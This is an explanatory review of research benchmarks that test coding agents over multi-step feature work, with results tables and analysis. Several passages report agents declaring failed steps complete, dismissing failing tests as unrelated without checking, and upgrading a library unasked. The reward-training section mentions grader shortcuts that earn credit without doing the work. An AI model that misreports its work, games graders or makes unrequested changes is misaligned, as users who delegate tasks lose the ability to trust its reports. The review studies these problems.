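Young programs and mature repositories may not be comparable, for several reasons. Mature projects have had years of review and repair, and projects that became unmanageable may have been less likely to last long enough to be sampled. In a program of a few hundred lines, one overgrown main function can hold most of the mass, while in a large library, thousands of small functions reduce the share held by any one function. Many of the SlopCodeBench problems are also command-line tools, which need a lot of branching just to read their options.

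There is some evidence that polish doesn't explain the gap. Projects with fewer than 100 stars have an average erosion of 0.33, the same as projects with 1,000 to 10,000 stars, and the most popular group has 0.37. The least popular projects presumably get less review, yet their code is no more eroded. However, stars don't measure a project's age or size. A fairer test would have programmers work through the same 36 specifications as the agents, or have agents re-implement a project's real commits, as *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* does.

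High verbosity is not always a mistake either. The transformers library, which the AI company Hugging Face maintains, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. It keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, which duplicates much of the code.

#### After January 2024

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether the human repositories changed once AI assistance became common. In 321 projects with at least three sampled commits both before and after January 2024, the median change was +0.002 for verbosity and +0.014 for erosion. Verbosity was higher in the later period in 55% of the projects, and erosion in 59%.

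They see this as consistent with a small increase in poor code, and far below what an agent adds in one step. The comparison with agents holds for verbosity, where an agent adds seven times as much, but the change in erosion is about half of what an agent adds in a step. It is also less than the median project would gain over three sampled commits at its usual rate, so the figures can be explained without AI. The figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because nobody recorded which commits had AI help, and averages over a whole repository change slowly when most of its code is old.

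### Asking for better code

Agents may write eroded code because nobody asks for anything better. To see whether a better prompt would help, Orlanski and colleagues tested two alternatives to the standard one on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists patterns to avoid, including oversized functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

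| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
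| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt reduced erosion, averaged over all steps, by 34% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5. These reductions are larger than the one in the paper's abstract, which is up to a third for initial verbosity and erosion and is about right for verbosity. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository, so the twofold gap between agents and humans is partly due to the standard prompt.

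The code started out better but still got worse from step to step at much the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first step and the last.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may explain part of this. From the second step on, it also includes an instruction to focus only on adding the new features. An agent that follows this instruction will write its additions neatly and leave its older code alone. The plan-first prompt calls for refactoring at every step but doesn't specify whether this includes code from earlier steps. Neither prompt includes a separate cleanup step, so the results don't show what effect one would have.

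The prompts made the code look better but did not improve results. The strict rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and the cost per step rose by about 12%. Most of the fall comes from GPT-5.5, and with only 36 problems it could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign of the improvement one would expect if erosion made agents fail.

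### Whether erosion predicts later failure

Orlanski and colleagues tested this more directly by correlating the state of the code after one step with the agent's results on the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or -1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next step's pass rate | Correlation with next step's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | -0.02 | 0.17 |
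| Duplicated lines | -0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the worst function | -0.12 | 0.36 |
| Total lines of code | -0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will succeed. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the measure, with thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 and different weights for function length, and the strongest correlation with the pass rate was only -0.14. The number of lines in the program predicts success better. It also predicts cost much better, since an agent has to read more of a longer program before changing it.

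Even the result for lines of code may have little to do with maintainability. Programs grow with every step, so if later steps are also harder, longer programs will fail more often however well the agent wrote them. Erosion also tends to rise over the steps, so the same confounding should make it correlate with failure, yet that correlation is close to zero. Pan and colleagues likewise find that static properties of the code do not predict later failure.

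So erosion mostly accompanies the agents' failures and does not predict them, at least over a handful of steps. It may still matter to people, because a main function with a complexity of 92 is hard for a human to follow, while an agent can read all 240 lines at once and add another branch. Damage might also appear only after twenty or fifty features, when the program would no longer fit comfortably into what a model can read at once, but eight steps are too few to tell.

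### Newer models

Snorkel AI now lists 34 runs, including some of models released after the paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate, 16.3%, but it solved only three more steps than GPT-5.5. The best core rate has risen from 67% to 74%, with Claude Opus 5.5, and the best isolated rate from 28% to 32%, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Harbor's *gabeorlanski/slopcodebench* now offers all 36 SlopCodeBench problems as tasks that anyone can run, so newer models may have seen them in training. If they did, it has not helped much. Orlanski and colleagues criticise SWE-CI for the same risk, because it draws on public repositories.

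It is unclear why the strict rate has barely moved. All-or-nothing grading would hold it down even if agents made fewer mistakes at each step. Some tests might also expect behaviour that the specifications leave open, which would limit every model's score. Without results from human programmers on the same problems, we can't tell how high a careful reader of the specifications could score.

Verbosity has fallen much further than erosion in the newest code. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest listed effort setting, scores 0.16 for verbosity, below the human average of 0.19, but 0.56 for erosion. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the second-best strict rate on the leaderboard, 15.3%, but the worst erosion, 0.79. Different prompts may explain some of these differences, since the leaderboard includes several runs from the prompting experiment and does not show which prompt each run used.

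Three of the newer models have results at both medium and very high effort. All three had lower erosion at very high effort. Opus 5.5 had the largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.50, but its cost per step rose from $0.99 to $4.17 and its strict rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8%.

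## FeatureArc: one feature extended without anyone reporting errors

FeatureArc gives an agent a real repository and has it build one feature in several steps, without telling it whether any step worked. Agents in SlopCodeBench don't learn their test results either, but Orlanski and colleagues mainly studied how the code's structure changed. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, traced where each error began, whether the agent noticed it, and what the agent's own tests had shown.

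### Four levels of delegation

Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation, loosely modelled on the levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the user says after a failed step |
|---|---|
| 1 | How to fix it |
| 2 | Which behaviour is wrong |
| 3 | Only that the step failed |
| 4 | Nothing, just the specification for the next step |

At the first three levels, somebody else has already found the error, but at level 4 the agent has to find it itself, or it will build the next step on top of it. Tencent's internal evaluations had covered only levels 1 to 3, so they could not show whether a model finds its own earlier mistakes.

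Results from BOBA-Bench roughly indicate how much a user's feedback helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, as at level 3, the agents repaired about 30% of their failed requests. Repeating the message for up to eight rounds raised this to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once, which is closer to level 2, helped about as much as three rounds of that message.

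Most people don't yet work at level 4. Tencent's own users asked for an extension in only 18% of their first follow-ups to a coding request. They more often added a constraint (30%) or clarified the original request (20%).

### Recovering features from project histories

Wang and colleagues at Tencent first tried splitting single feature requests into steps, but the steps hardly depended on one another. The team therefore searched project histories for features that developers had extended several times.

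In one task, the first step adds a function `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. The third lets runs take files as input and adds `files.upload()`. If `app.run()` returned the wrong identifier, `app.runAndWait()` would probably wait for the wrong run.

Language models did most of the work of building FeatureArc. They linked commits that shared code, file history or imports, searched these links for successive extensions of one feature, and checked the candidates against the code and tests. The pipeline then removed the feature from the final version of the code to create a starting point, and added it back one step at a time to get a reference version for each step. The rest of the repository stays as it was in the final version, which makes each step easy to test but means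 the agent works with surrounding code that developers may already have adapted to the feature.

Each specification describes the required behaviour and lists the names, function signatures, constants and error messages that the tests rely on. As in SWE-CI, this leaves the agent fewer design decisions to make.

Wang and colleagues sampled 100 candidates, 25 each in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. They excluded seven with defects and, after a manual check, kept 73 tasks with 263 steps from 53 repositories. Each task has two to ten steps, with an average of 3.6. The median step changes 426 lines of source code in the developers' version. On average, 54% of the files changed in a later step were also changed in an earlier one.

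### Step checks and the final check

After each step, hidden tests check new and existing behaviour, and all must pass, as in SWE-bench. Whatever the result, the agent receives the next specification and continues from its own code. After the last step, a final check tests the complete feature and the project's older behaviour.

A run can pass the last step's check even though the feature as a whole is broken. Of the 273 runs that passed it, 69 failed the final check. The published counts imply that about 58 of these 69 had failed an earlier step and about 11 had passed every step. Most of the errors the last step's check missed were therefore old ones that nobody had repaired.

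### Results for ten agents

The ten agents attempted all 73 tasks, with up to four hours for each step. The middle column gives the pass rate for later steps when every earlier step had passed.

| Agent | First step | Later steps, if all earlier ones passed | Whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 79.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 75.0% | 34.2% |
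| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 70.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 65.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 66.2% | 23.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.0% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 64.5% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 61.5% | 17.8% |
| All ten | 62.7% | 70.1% | 28.5% |

Success falls by more than half between the first step and the whole feature, but failures can add up this way even if the agents' code gets no harder to extend. On two-step tasks, an agent that passes the first step 62.7% of the time and the second 70.1% of the time would complete 44% of features, and the actual figure is 44.4%. Among runs that passed every earlier step, the pass rate at later steps stays between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend. Runs that get that far tend to involve easier tasks and stronger agents, though, which could hide a modest decline.

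Agents did worse on longer tasks than this calculation predicts. They completed only 1.5% of runs on tasks with five or more steps, or two runs, both by Grok 4.7. These tasks average about six steps, for which the predicted rate is 11%. Technical debt could explain the shortfall, but there seem to be only 13 such tasks, and features that took developers many steps may be harder from the start.

About half of the failures began at the first step, before the agent had any code of its own to build on. In 36.2% of all runs, the agent failed the first step and never recovered. In another 20.7%, it first failed at the second step, and in 13.2%, at a later one.

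First-step scores also rank the agents in much the same order as whole-feature scores (rank correlation 0.87). A single-task benchmark would therefore have compared the agents reasonably well, but it would have been a poor measure of how often they finish a feature.

### How one error spreads

Agents passed a step's new-behaviour tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous step, but only 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Some features are harder than others, which would produce a gap even if errors never spread. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at 109 cases in which several agents faced the same step and only some of them had passed the one before. The gap was still large, with pass rates of 72.6% for agents that had passed the previous step and 29.0% for those that had failed it.

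The agents that had passed the previous step were probably stronger on average, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the error. The gap also appears within every agent's results, but the tasks differ in that comparison. SWE-Maintain (Pan et al.) holds both the agent and the task fixed.

To find the causes, Wang and colleagues had language models label each failed step using the code, the test results and the record of the agent's work. Errors from earlier steps contributed to 72.9% of failed later steps, fully explaining 47.1% of the failures and partly explaining 25.9%. Once a run had failed a step, an average of 85.1% of its remaining steps also failed.

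Some of this spread is automatic. If `app.runAndWait()` calls a broken `app.run()`, its tests can fail even if the agent wrote `app.runAndWait()` correctly. A missing name can stop the test suite from compiling, so that none of its tests run. The suite did not compile in 18.1% of the steps that failed their new-behaviour tests. Of the names missing from the agents' code, 30.5% appeared in an earlier step's specification, so an agent that forgot a function in step one could fail every new test in step two. These are inherited failures in Pan and colleagues' sense, and they can happen even when the code is easy to extend.

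### Earlier errors that agents miss

In 94.9% of the steps that followed a failed step, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 steps and repaired it in 34 of them. Detection therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair, although the errors that agents noticed may have been easier to fix. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed step, 14 passed the final check.

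Agents also worked in much the same way after a failure as after a success. For the nine agents run in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was 4 to 18% higher after a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing in both cases.

Three language models decided by majority vote whether an agent had noticed its error. The first author also labelled 180 steps without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them about noticing in 56 of 60 applicable cases. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because somebody who always answered "unnoticed" would have agreed about as often. But even if the models had overlooked an agent noticing its error in all four disputed cases, a similar error rate throughout would still leave the share of unnoticed errors close to 90%. A bigger concern is that Hunyuan 4 Preview, Tencent's own model, was both one of the judges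 and one of the agents under evaluation.

An unfair hidden test could also make correct code look like an error that the agent failed to notice. To check for this, the first author examined 60 steps in which the agent's own tests had passed and the hidden ones had not. A specification explicitly stated the expected behaviour in 34 steps, and it followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the starting repository in the other 14. This is reassuring, although the check was not independent. Test quality seems to be a bigger problem in BOBA-Bench, where a model that reran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the tests.

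### Why passing tests reassure too easily

Agents usually test their work before moving on. In FeatureArc, the agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of steps. Only 52.7% of those steps passed the hidden new-behaviour tests, compared with 50.4% of all steps and 45.2% of steps where the last test run had failed.

The previous step's result says far more about whether the new behaviour works:

| Previous step | Hidden pass rate, all steps | Hidden pass rate, last self-test passed |
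|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test adds only one or two percentage points in either row.

One likely reason is that the agent writes the code and the tests from the same reading of the specification. If an agent in the shop example thinks Norwegian tax is 15%, it may write code that charges 15% and a test that expects 15%, and the test will pass. Wang and colleagues found 239 steps in which the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Each was either a first step or came directly after a passed one. In 54.4% of these steps, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong, and in another 24.3%, it had missed a case or built only part of what the specification asked for.

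Steps still passed more often when the agent's checks covered every requirement (54.9%) than when they covered only some (42.1%). But an agent that checks every requirement may also write code more carefully, so the tests may not have caused the difference.

Agents ended 367 steps with a failing test, and in 321 of these they claimed that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. Some of these claims were probably right, since such steps often passed the hidden tests. But agents checked whether the failure predated the step, by running the same test on the step's starting code, in only 23 of the 321 cases. Even when a failure did predate the step, the agent may have caused it in an earlier one.

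Cuadron and Gupta found much the same with different tasks and another harness. Their agents ran tests on 97% of requests, but a passing run lowered the rate of hidden failures only from 8.6% to 8.3%. Asking another model to review the work didn't solve the problem either. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of finished implementations, one correct and one wrong. The models judged both implementations correctly in only 4 to 19% of pairs, depending on the model. Lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected about half of the correct code.

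Asking agents for more tests may not help. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment on SWE-bench in which prompting for more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome. Many of the agents' tests were closer to probes, which show what the code does without stating what it should do. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a test that states a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair.

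Real use can expose what such tests miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents writing their own version of `make`, a tool that builds other software. The agents' tests all passed, but at first their `make` could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, and found many missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

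### Why regressions look rare here and common in SWE-CI

At first sight, FeatureArc and SWE-CI disagree about regressions. In SWE-CI, most models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of their tasks. Wang and colleagues report a regression rate of only 3.3%. However, the two figures count different things over different sets of runs:

| | SWE-CI | FeatureArc |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the count | All | Only those whose finished feature works |
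| Broken tests that count | Any test that used to pass | Tests of behaviour older than the feature |
| Regressions that the agent later repairs | Count | Don't count |
| Changes per run | Up to 20 rounds | 3.6 steps on average |
| Agent may run tests | No | Yes |

The failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The 3.3% is about 7 of 215 runs and excludes the roughly 515 runs in which the finished feature did not work. Across all 730 runs, 11.1% failed the final tests of older behaviour, which implies a rate of about 14% among those with a broken feature. Wang and colleagues also counted runs that passed the new-behaviour tests at every step but failed the final test of the feature, and found a rate of 7.3%.

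The number of changes matters just as much, because a regression rate that looks reassuring over a short feature can become a serious problem over a longer project. In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta, like Chen and colleagues, count a regression even if the agent later repairs it, but they let the agent run tests. Their agents caused regressions in about 2.5% of requests. At a constant rate, 9% of runs with 3.6 requests and 40% of runs with 20 would have at least one regression. The actual share over 20 requests was 23 to 43%, depending on the model. SWE-CI's rates are higher still, probably in part because its agents aren't allowed to run tests.

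FeatureArc agents can also more easily remember what they built, because they keep the same conversation from step to step, while each BOBA-Bench request starts a new one. In BOBA-Bench, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (short annotations that change how a function behaves) to cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Two of them could each register a command when used alone. The next request asked for decorators that could be combined. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its redesign worked for combined decorators but broke two tests from the previous request.

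This regression broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, as did 85% of the regressions that were the first failure in a BOBA-Bench chain. So the agent usually broke its own recent work, whereas the regressions that Jiang and colleagues tracked in SWE-CI all affected behaviour inherited from human developers.

### What the scores leave out

A persistent conversation is realistic for a user who builds a feature in one sitting, but later maintainers usually start without that history. Keeping the conversation might also make an agent slower to question its earlier work, though BOBA-Bench gives little reason to think that a fresh start would fix this. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted three agents in new conversations on the same broken code, two failed the next request about as often as before and one failed slightly more often.

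Long conversations don't seem to explain the failures either. Harnesses compress a conversation when it grows too long, which might make an agent forget an earlier requirement. But in FeatureArc, the success rate was only about five or six percentage points lower in steps with compression, whereas it differed by almost 48 points between steps that followed a success and steps that followed a failure.

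Each score measures a model and its harness together. Nine agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the Claude model may have had an advantage over the other eight in Claude Code. In BOBA-Bench, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 29 percentage points fewer chains in Codex CLI than in the standard harness, though GPT-5.6 did equally well in two of the harnesses. The smaller gaps between agents are also uncertain because there are only 73 tasks. Hunyuan's score of 34.2% has a 95% interval of 23.3% to 45.2%, which includes the scores of five other agents.

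FeatureArc also does not measure code structure. An agent that pastes the same tax rule into three files gets the same score as one that writes a single function, as long as all three copies stay correct until the final check.

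## Multi-step SWE and SWE-Milestone: long chains of large changes

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses longer chains of larger changes than FeatureArc does. The benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total, between 5 and 15 per task, and agents get two to four hours for each step. The first step of one task is to write a PHP interpreter, and the reference solution for that step is about 37,000 lines of C.

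Each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous step, and the run continues even if that step failed. A task counts as solved only if every step passes.

### Four kinds of work

| Family | Tasks | What each step asks for | Example | Solved, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Make another group of functions faster without changing their output | The encryption library BoringSSL | 15.0% |
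| Migration | 13 | Move an old program to the next version of its platform | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 13.9% |
| Feature implementation | 18 | Add what a real project added in a later release | A client for the Tor anonymity network | 5.1% |
| Version upgrade | 20 | Follow the next version of a language or standard | A Lua interpreter, from Lua 5.1 to 5.5 | 2.9% |

Zeng and colleagues take the requirements from published material, such as language manuals, release notes or the behaviour of the original program, and where they can, they build the hidden tests from the same material. The tests run the program from the outside, so the agent can organise its code as it likes. About half of the tasks start from an empty folder or a skeleton, and the rest start from existing open-source code.

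The optimisation tasks are a poor test of maintainability because a slow function seldom makes the next one harder to speed up. An agent passes a step only if its code is faster than the reference solution, and in 88% of the failed steps the code produced correct output but was too slow.

### From Lua 5.1 to Lua 5.5

Lua is a small programming language that many games use for scripting. In the first step of the Lua task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 in Java. It gets the reference manual, the official test suite and some sample programs, but no internet access. In each of the next four steps, the agent replaces the supported version with a newer one. The instruction for the fourth step is to make the program "implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now".

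The third step changes behaviour that the first two required. Up to version 5.2, standard Lua stores every number as a floating-point number, and `10 / 2` prints `5`. Lua 5.3 adds a separate integer type, and the same expression prints `5.0`. The agent has to work out which existing behaviour must change and keep nearly everything else working.

An interpreter that treats every number as a Java floating-point value can pass all the tests for Lua 5.1, but its arithmetic, comparisons, table lookups and printing may all need changes when a later version adds integers. The agent can make most of these changes in one place if a few shared functions handle numbers, but if the same logic is scattered through the program, it has to find every copy, as with patch A in the shop example. No test for Lua 5.1 distinguishes the two designs, so adding integers is the kind of step where a delayed maintainability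 signal should appear.

One weakness is that Lua's history is public, so a model may have seen the changes for step three in training before it starts step one. Zeng and colleagues can't rule out that the projects they used include material that models have memorized.

### Results for nine models

Each model attempted every task four times. The last column leaves out the optimisation tasks and follows from the published rates for each family.

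| Model | Steps passed | Whole tasks solved | Solved, without optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
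| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks, including 16 of the 20 version upgrades, were not solved by any model. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second because of its results on optimisation tasks, where it succeeded in 45.8% of runs. On the other three task families, it did no better than Gemini 4 Argon. The gap between the top two models is too small to be meaningful, since the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

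Results varied a lot between attempts at the same task. Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% at least once, although only 10.1% of its runs succeeded.

### Difficulty or inherited damage

Agents passed 70.2% of steps that came after a passed step, but only 14.1% of steps that came after a failed one. Differences in difficulty alone could produce nearly the same figures, so the gap may not be due to building on broken code.

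Suppose 40% of runs are on easy tasks, where the agent passes each step with 75% probability, and 60% are on hard tasks, where the probability is 5%. Suppose also that no step affects any other. Agents would then pass 69% of the steps that immediately follow a success and 15% of those that immediately follow a failure, because a failure suggests that the task is hard.

Errors do spread in some cases. Most of the graders retest earlier behaviour at each step, so an unrepaired mistake can fail a step even if the new work is correct. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues still found a large gap when they compared different agents on the same step. But the figures from Multi-step SWE can't show how much of the gap comes from inherited errors.

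The decline over a task has the same problem. Across all models, the share of steps passed falls from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth. Zeng and colleagues publish the results of each step for one version upgrade, in which agents write a tool that processes Ethereum transactions and adapt it to 14 successive versions of the network's rules. Of 36 runs, between 13 and 16 passed each of the first seven steps, which does not look like steadily accumulating damage. Between three and six passed each of the last three steps, which introduced new cryptography, among other things. Three runs passed the thirteenth step and six passed the fourteenth, so at least three runs passed a step right after failing one.

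An evaluation must run the same step on different starting code to tell whether the step is hard in itself or earlier changes have damaged the code. Pan and colleagues do this in SWE-Maintain, while Zeng and colleagues leave it for future work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes another version of this comparison, which keeps the later task fixed and varies who wrote the patch before it.

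### Stopping early and reporting success

Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time, leaving well over an hour.

To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had a model label 2,157 of their final reports:

| What the agent reported | Share of failed steps |
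|---|---|
| The step is complete, with no known problem | 52% |
| A specific test fails or a feature is missing | 26% |
| Time is running out | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

In the second row, agents knew that something was wrong and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The first row is worse for anyone who delegates work, because the agent's report gives them no reason to check the code. When an agent reported success without naming a problem, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps, so these reports were weak evidence of success.

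A report of success was more informative from some models than from others. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported success, its steps failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%. Opus 5.5 also labelled the reports, including its own, which could have biased the labels, though it was not told which model had written a report or whether the step had passed. A second round of labelling agreed with the first in 94.5% of cases.

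More time might not have helped, because when the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the sessions lasted about equally long. The cases that Zeng and colleagues examined suggest that what the agent compared its work with mattered more.

While migrating an old Java application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, and two web requests then went to the wrong place. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but compared its program with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the change. Agents in FeatureArc seldom noticed their own earlier errors. When an agent misreads a task and writes tests based on that misreading, an outside reference, such as the original program or an independent test suite, can expose the mistake.

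Earlier code can be a misleading reference, however. While extending PDAL, a library for processing 3D scans, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid number where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the result because the previous release also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left.

### Recovering milestones from a project's history

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that Multi-step SWE lacks. Its benchmark has 98 milestones from seven open-source projects in five languages. A milestone is a group of commits that together achieve one goal, such as moving a program to a new version of its database library. On average, the developers changed 570 lines to complete a milestone.

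Deng and colleagues chose this unit because single commits range from typo fixes to major features, while a full release merges hundreds of changes that depend on one another. Commits also follow the order in which people happened to finish them, and two neighbouring commits may have nothing to do with each other. The researchers therefore had to work out which milestones really need which others:

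1. Software lists the commits between two releases and discards those that don't touch the program's source code. It then checks who last changed each line. If one commit edits a line that an earlier commit wrote, the later commit depends on the earlier one.
2. A language model picks commits that begin a new theme and gathers related commits around them, until each commit belongs to exactly one milestone. It also looks for dependencies that share no lines, such as a call to a function from another milestone.
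3. The pipeline rebuilds the project in the new order. If a commit cannot be applied, an agent usually adds the missing dependency or moves the commit to another milestone.

The result is a graph with 109 dependencies. When an agent declares a milestone finished, the software tests a copy of the code and unlocks any milestones whose prerequisites are now complete. The agent cannot resubmit a milestone, but it keeps working in the same code and session.

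The selection favours work in which errors can spread. For one release of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a human annotator grouped 373 commits into milestones, and the pipeline kept 201. The pipeline dropped 39% of the small, independent bug fixes because they had too few links to other commits. Such fixes are common in ordinary maintenance, and an early mistake elsewhere is less likely to affect them.

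### Isolated and continuous work

Deng and colleagues ran the milestones in two ways. In isolated runs, each milestone starts from the developers' code. In continuous runs, it starts from the agent's own. The score for a milestone combines recall, which measures how much of the new behaviour works, with precision, which falls when older tests break:

```
recall    = tests fixed / tests the milestone should fix
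precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
score     = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

The overall score is the mean of the seven projects' average scores. Leading models score over 80% on isolated milestones, but in continuous runs the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 38.03%. The largest drop is on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completes more than 13.37% of milestones in continuous runs. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the comparison between isolated and continuous runs is still useful.

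Agents score lower on later milestones in continuous runs, but the isolated results show no similar decline. This is fairly good evidence that the later milestones were not simply harder, and that something about the continuous runs lowered the scores.

The size of the fall is less certain, partly because the high isolated scores result from how the researchers wrote the specifications. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone from the developers' code, looked at the tests it failed, and added any conventions it couldn't have guessed. They repeated this until leading models typically scored 80 to 90%. They also replayed whole sequences to find gaps that appear only there, but they had tuned the specifications to the developers' code, which agents in continuous runs don't have.

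The scoring also magnifies errors that persist. The tests that must keep passing seem to come from the developers' version of the project. If so, a test that an agent breaks early and never repairs counts as broken at every later milestone. Suppose an agent starts a milestone with 20 tests still failing because of an old mistake, then fixes all ten tests it should fix and breaks nothing else. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 11/31, or 0.35, so its score is 0.52. An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 to keep passing, so a fault in a shared module can lower every later score.

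This affects how to read the main finding of Deng and colleagues. As a run progresses, cumulative recall rises steadily while cumulative precision levels off. They conclude that agents can still build new features but cannot keep regressions from accumulating. That may be right, but unrepaired old regressions would produce the same curves even if agents caused few new ones.

Either way, the comparison measures the combined effect of inherited failures and technical debt. The examples suggest that inherited failures account for much of that effect. Deng and colleagues followed each broken test in the Opus 4.6 runs until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Ordinary logic errors started about 57% of the recorded failures, and they often kept later tests from running.

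Deng and colleagues also found clear cases of technical debt. In nushell, a command-line program, an agent turned a structured field in an error report into plain text, so other code could no longer inspect its type. It also left 35 lines of duplicate logic that the developers had removed. All the tests for the new behaviour passed. They expect such changes to compound over later milestones, but did not measure the effect of these particular ones.

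Agents also benefited from working on their own code. Through much of the first half of a sequence, they needed fewer turns than for the same milestones in isolation, at times about 17% fewer, probably because they already knew the project. Effort rose again later as they spent more time on errors.

### Using test results as a training reward

Environments like these can also train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can therefore learn to exploit any gap in the grader. Zeng and colleagues had to harden their graders even for evaluation, after finding shortcuts that earned credit without doing the work.

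Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *WEAVE*'s 3,200 training tasks and 300 test tasks from related pull requests. They link pull requests that change the same functions, settings or dependencies, and give more weight to parts of the project that rarely change. Each task combines two to eight pull requests into one specification, and the agent answers with a single patch. No further request follows the patch, so WEAVE is not a codebase evolution environment.

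Its main contribution to training is a score called Graph Credit. Each original pull request has its own tests, and its credit is the share of those tests that pass, capped at the lowest credit among the pull requests it depends on. The task's Graph Credit is the average credit across all the pull requests.

In one task, the agent has to add a database column, expose it in the program's data model, include it in the web interface and validate it in a form. Claude Opus 4.7 completed only the last two parts. The tests for those parts passed because they used a stand-in for the database. Seven of the 12 tests (58%) passed, but Graph Credit was zero because the first part was missing. This scoring prevents a model from earning rewards for parts whose prerequisites are missing, though it is harsh on code that might work once somebody adds the column.

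The full reward has four terms:

```
reward = 0.50 · Graph Credit
       + 0.15 · share of new-behaviour tests that pass
       + 0.25 if the whole task is solved
       - 0.10 · regression penalty
```

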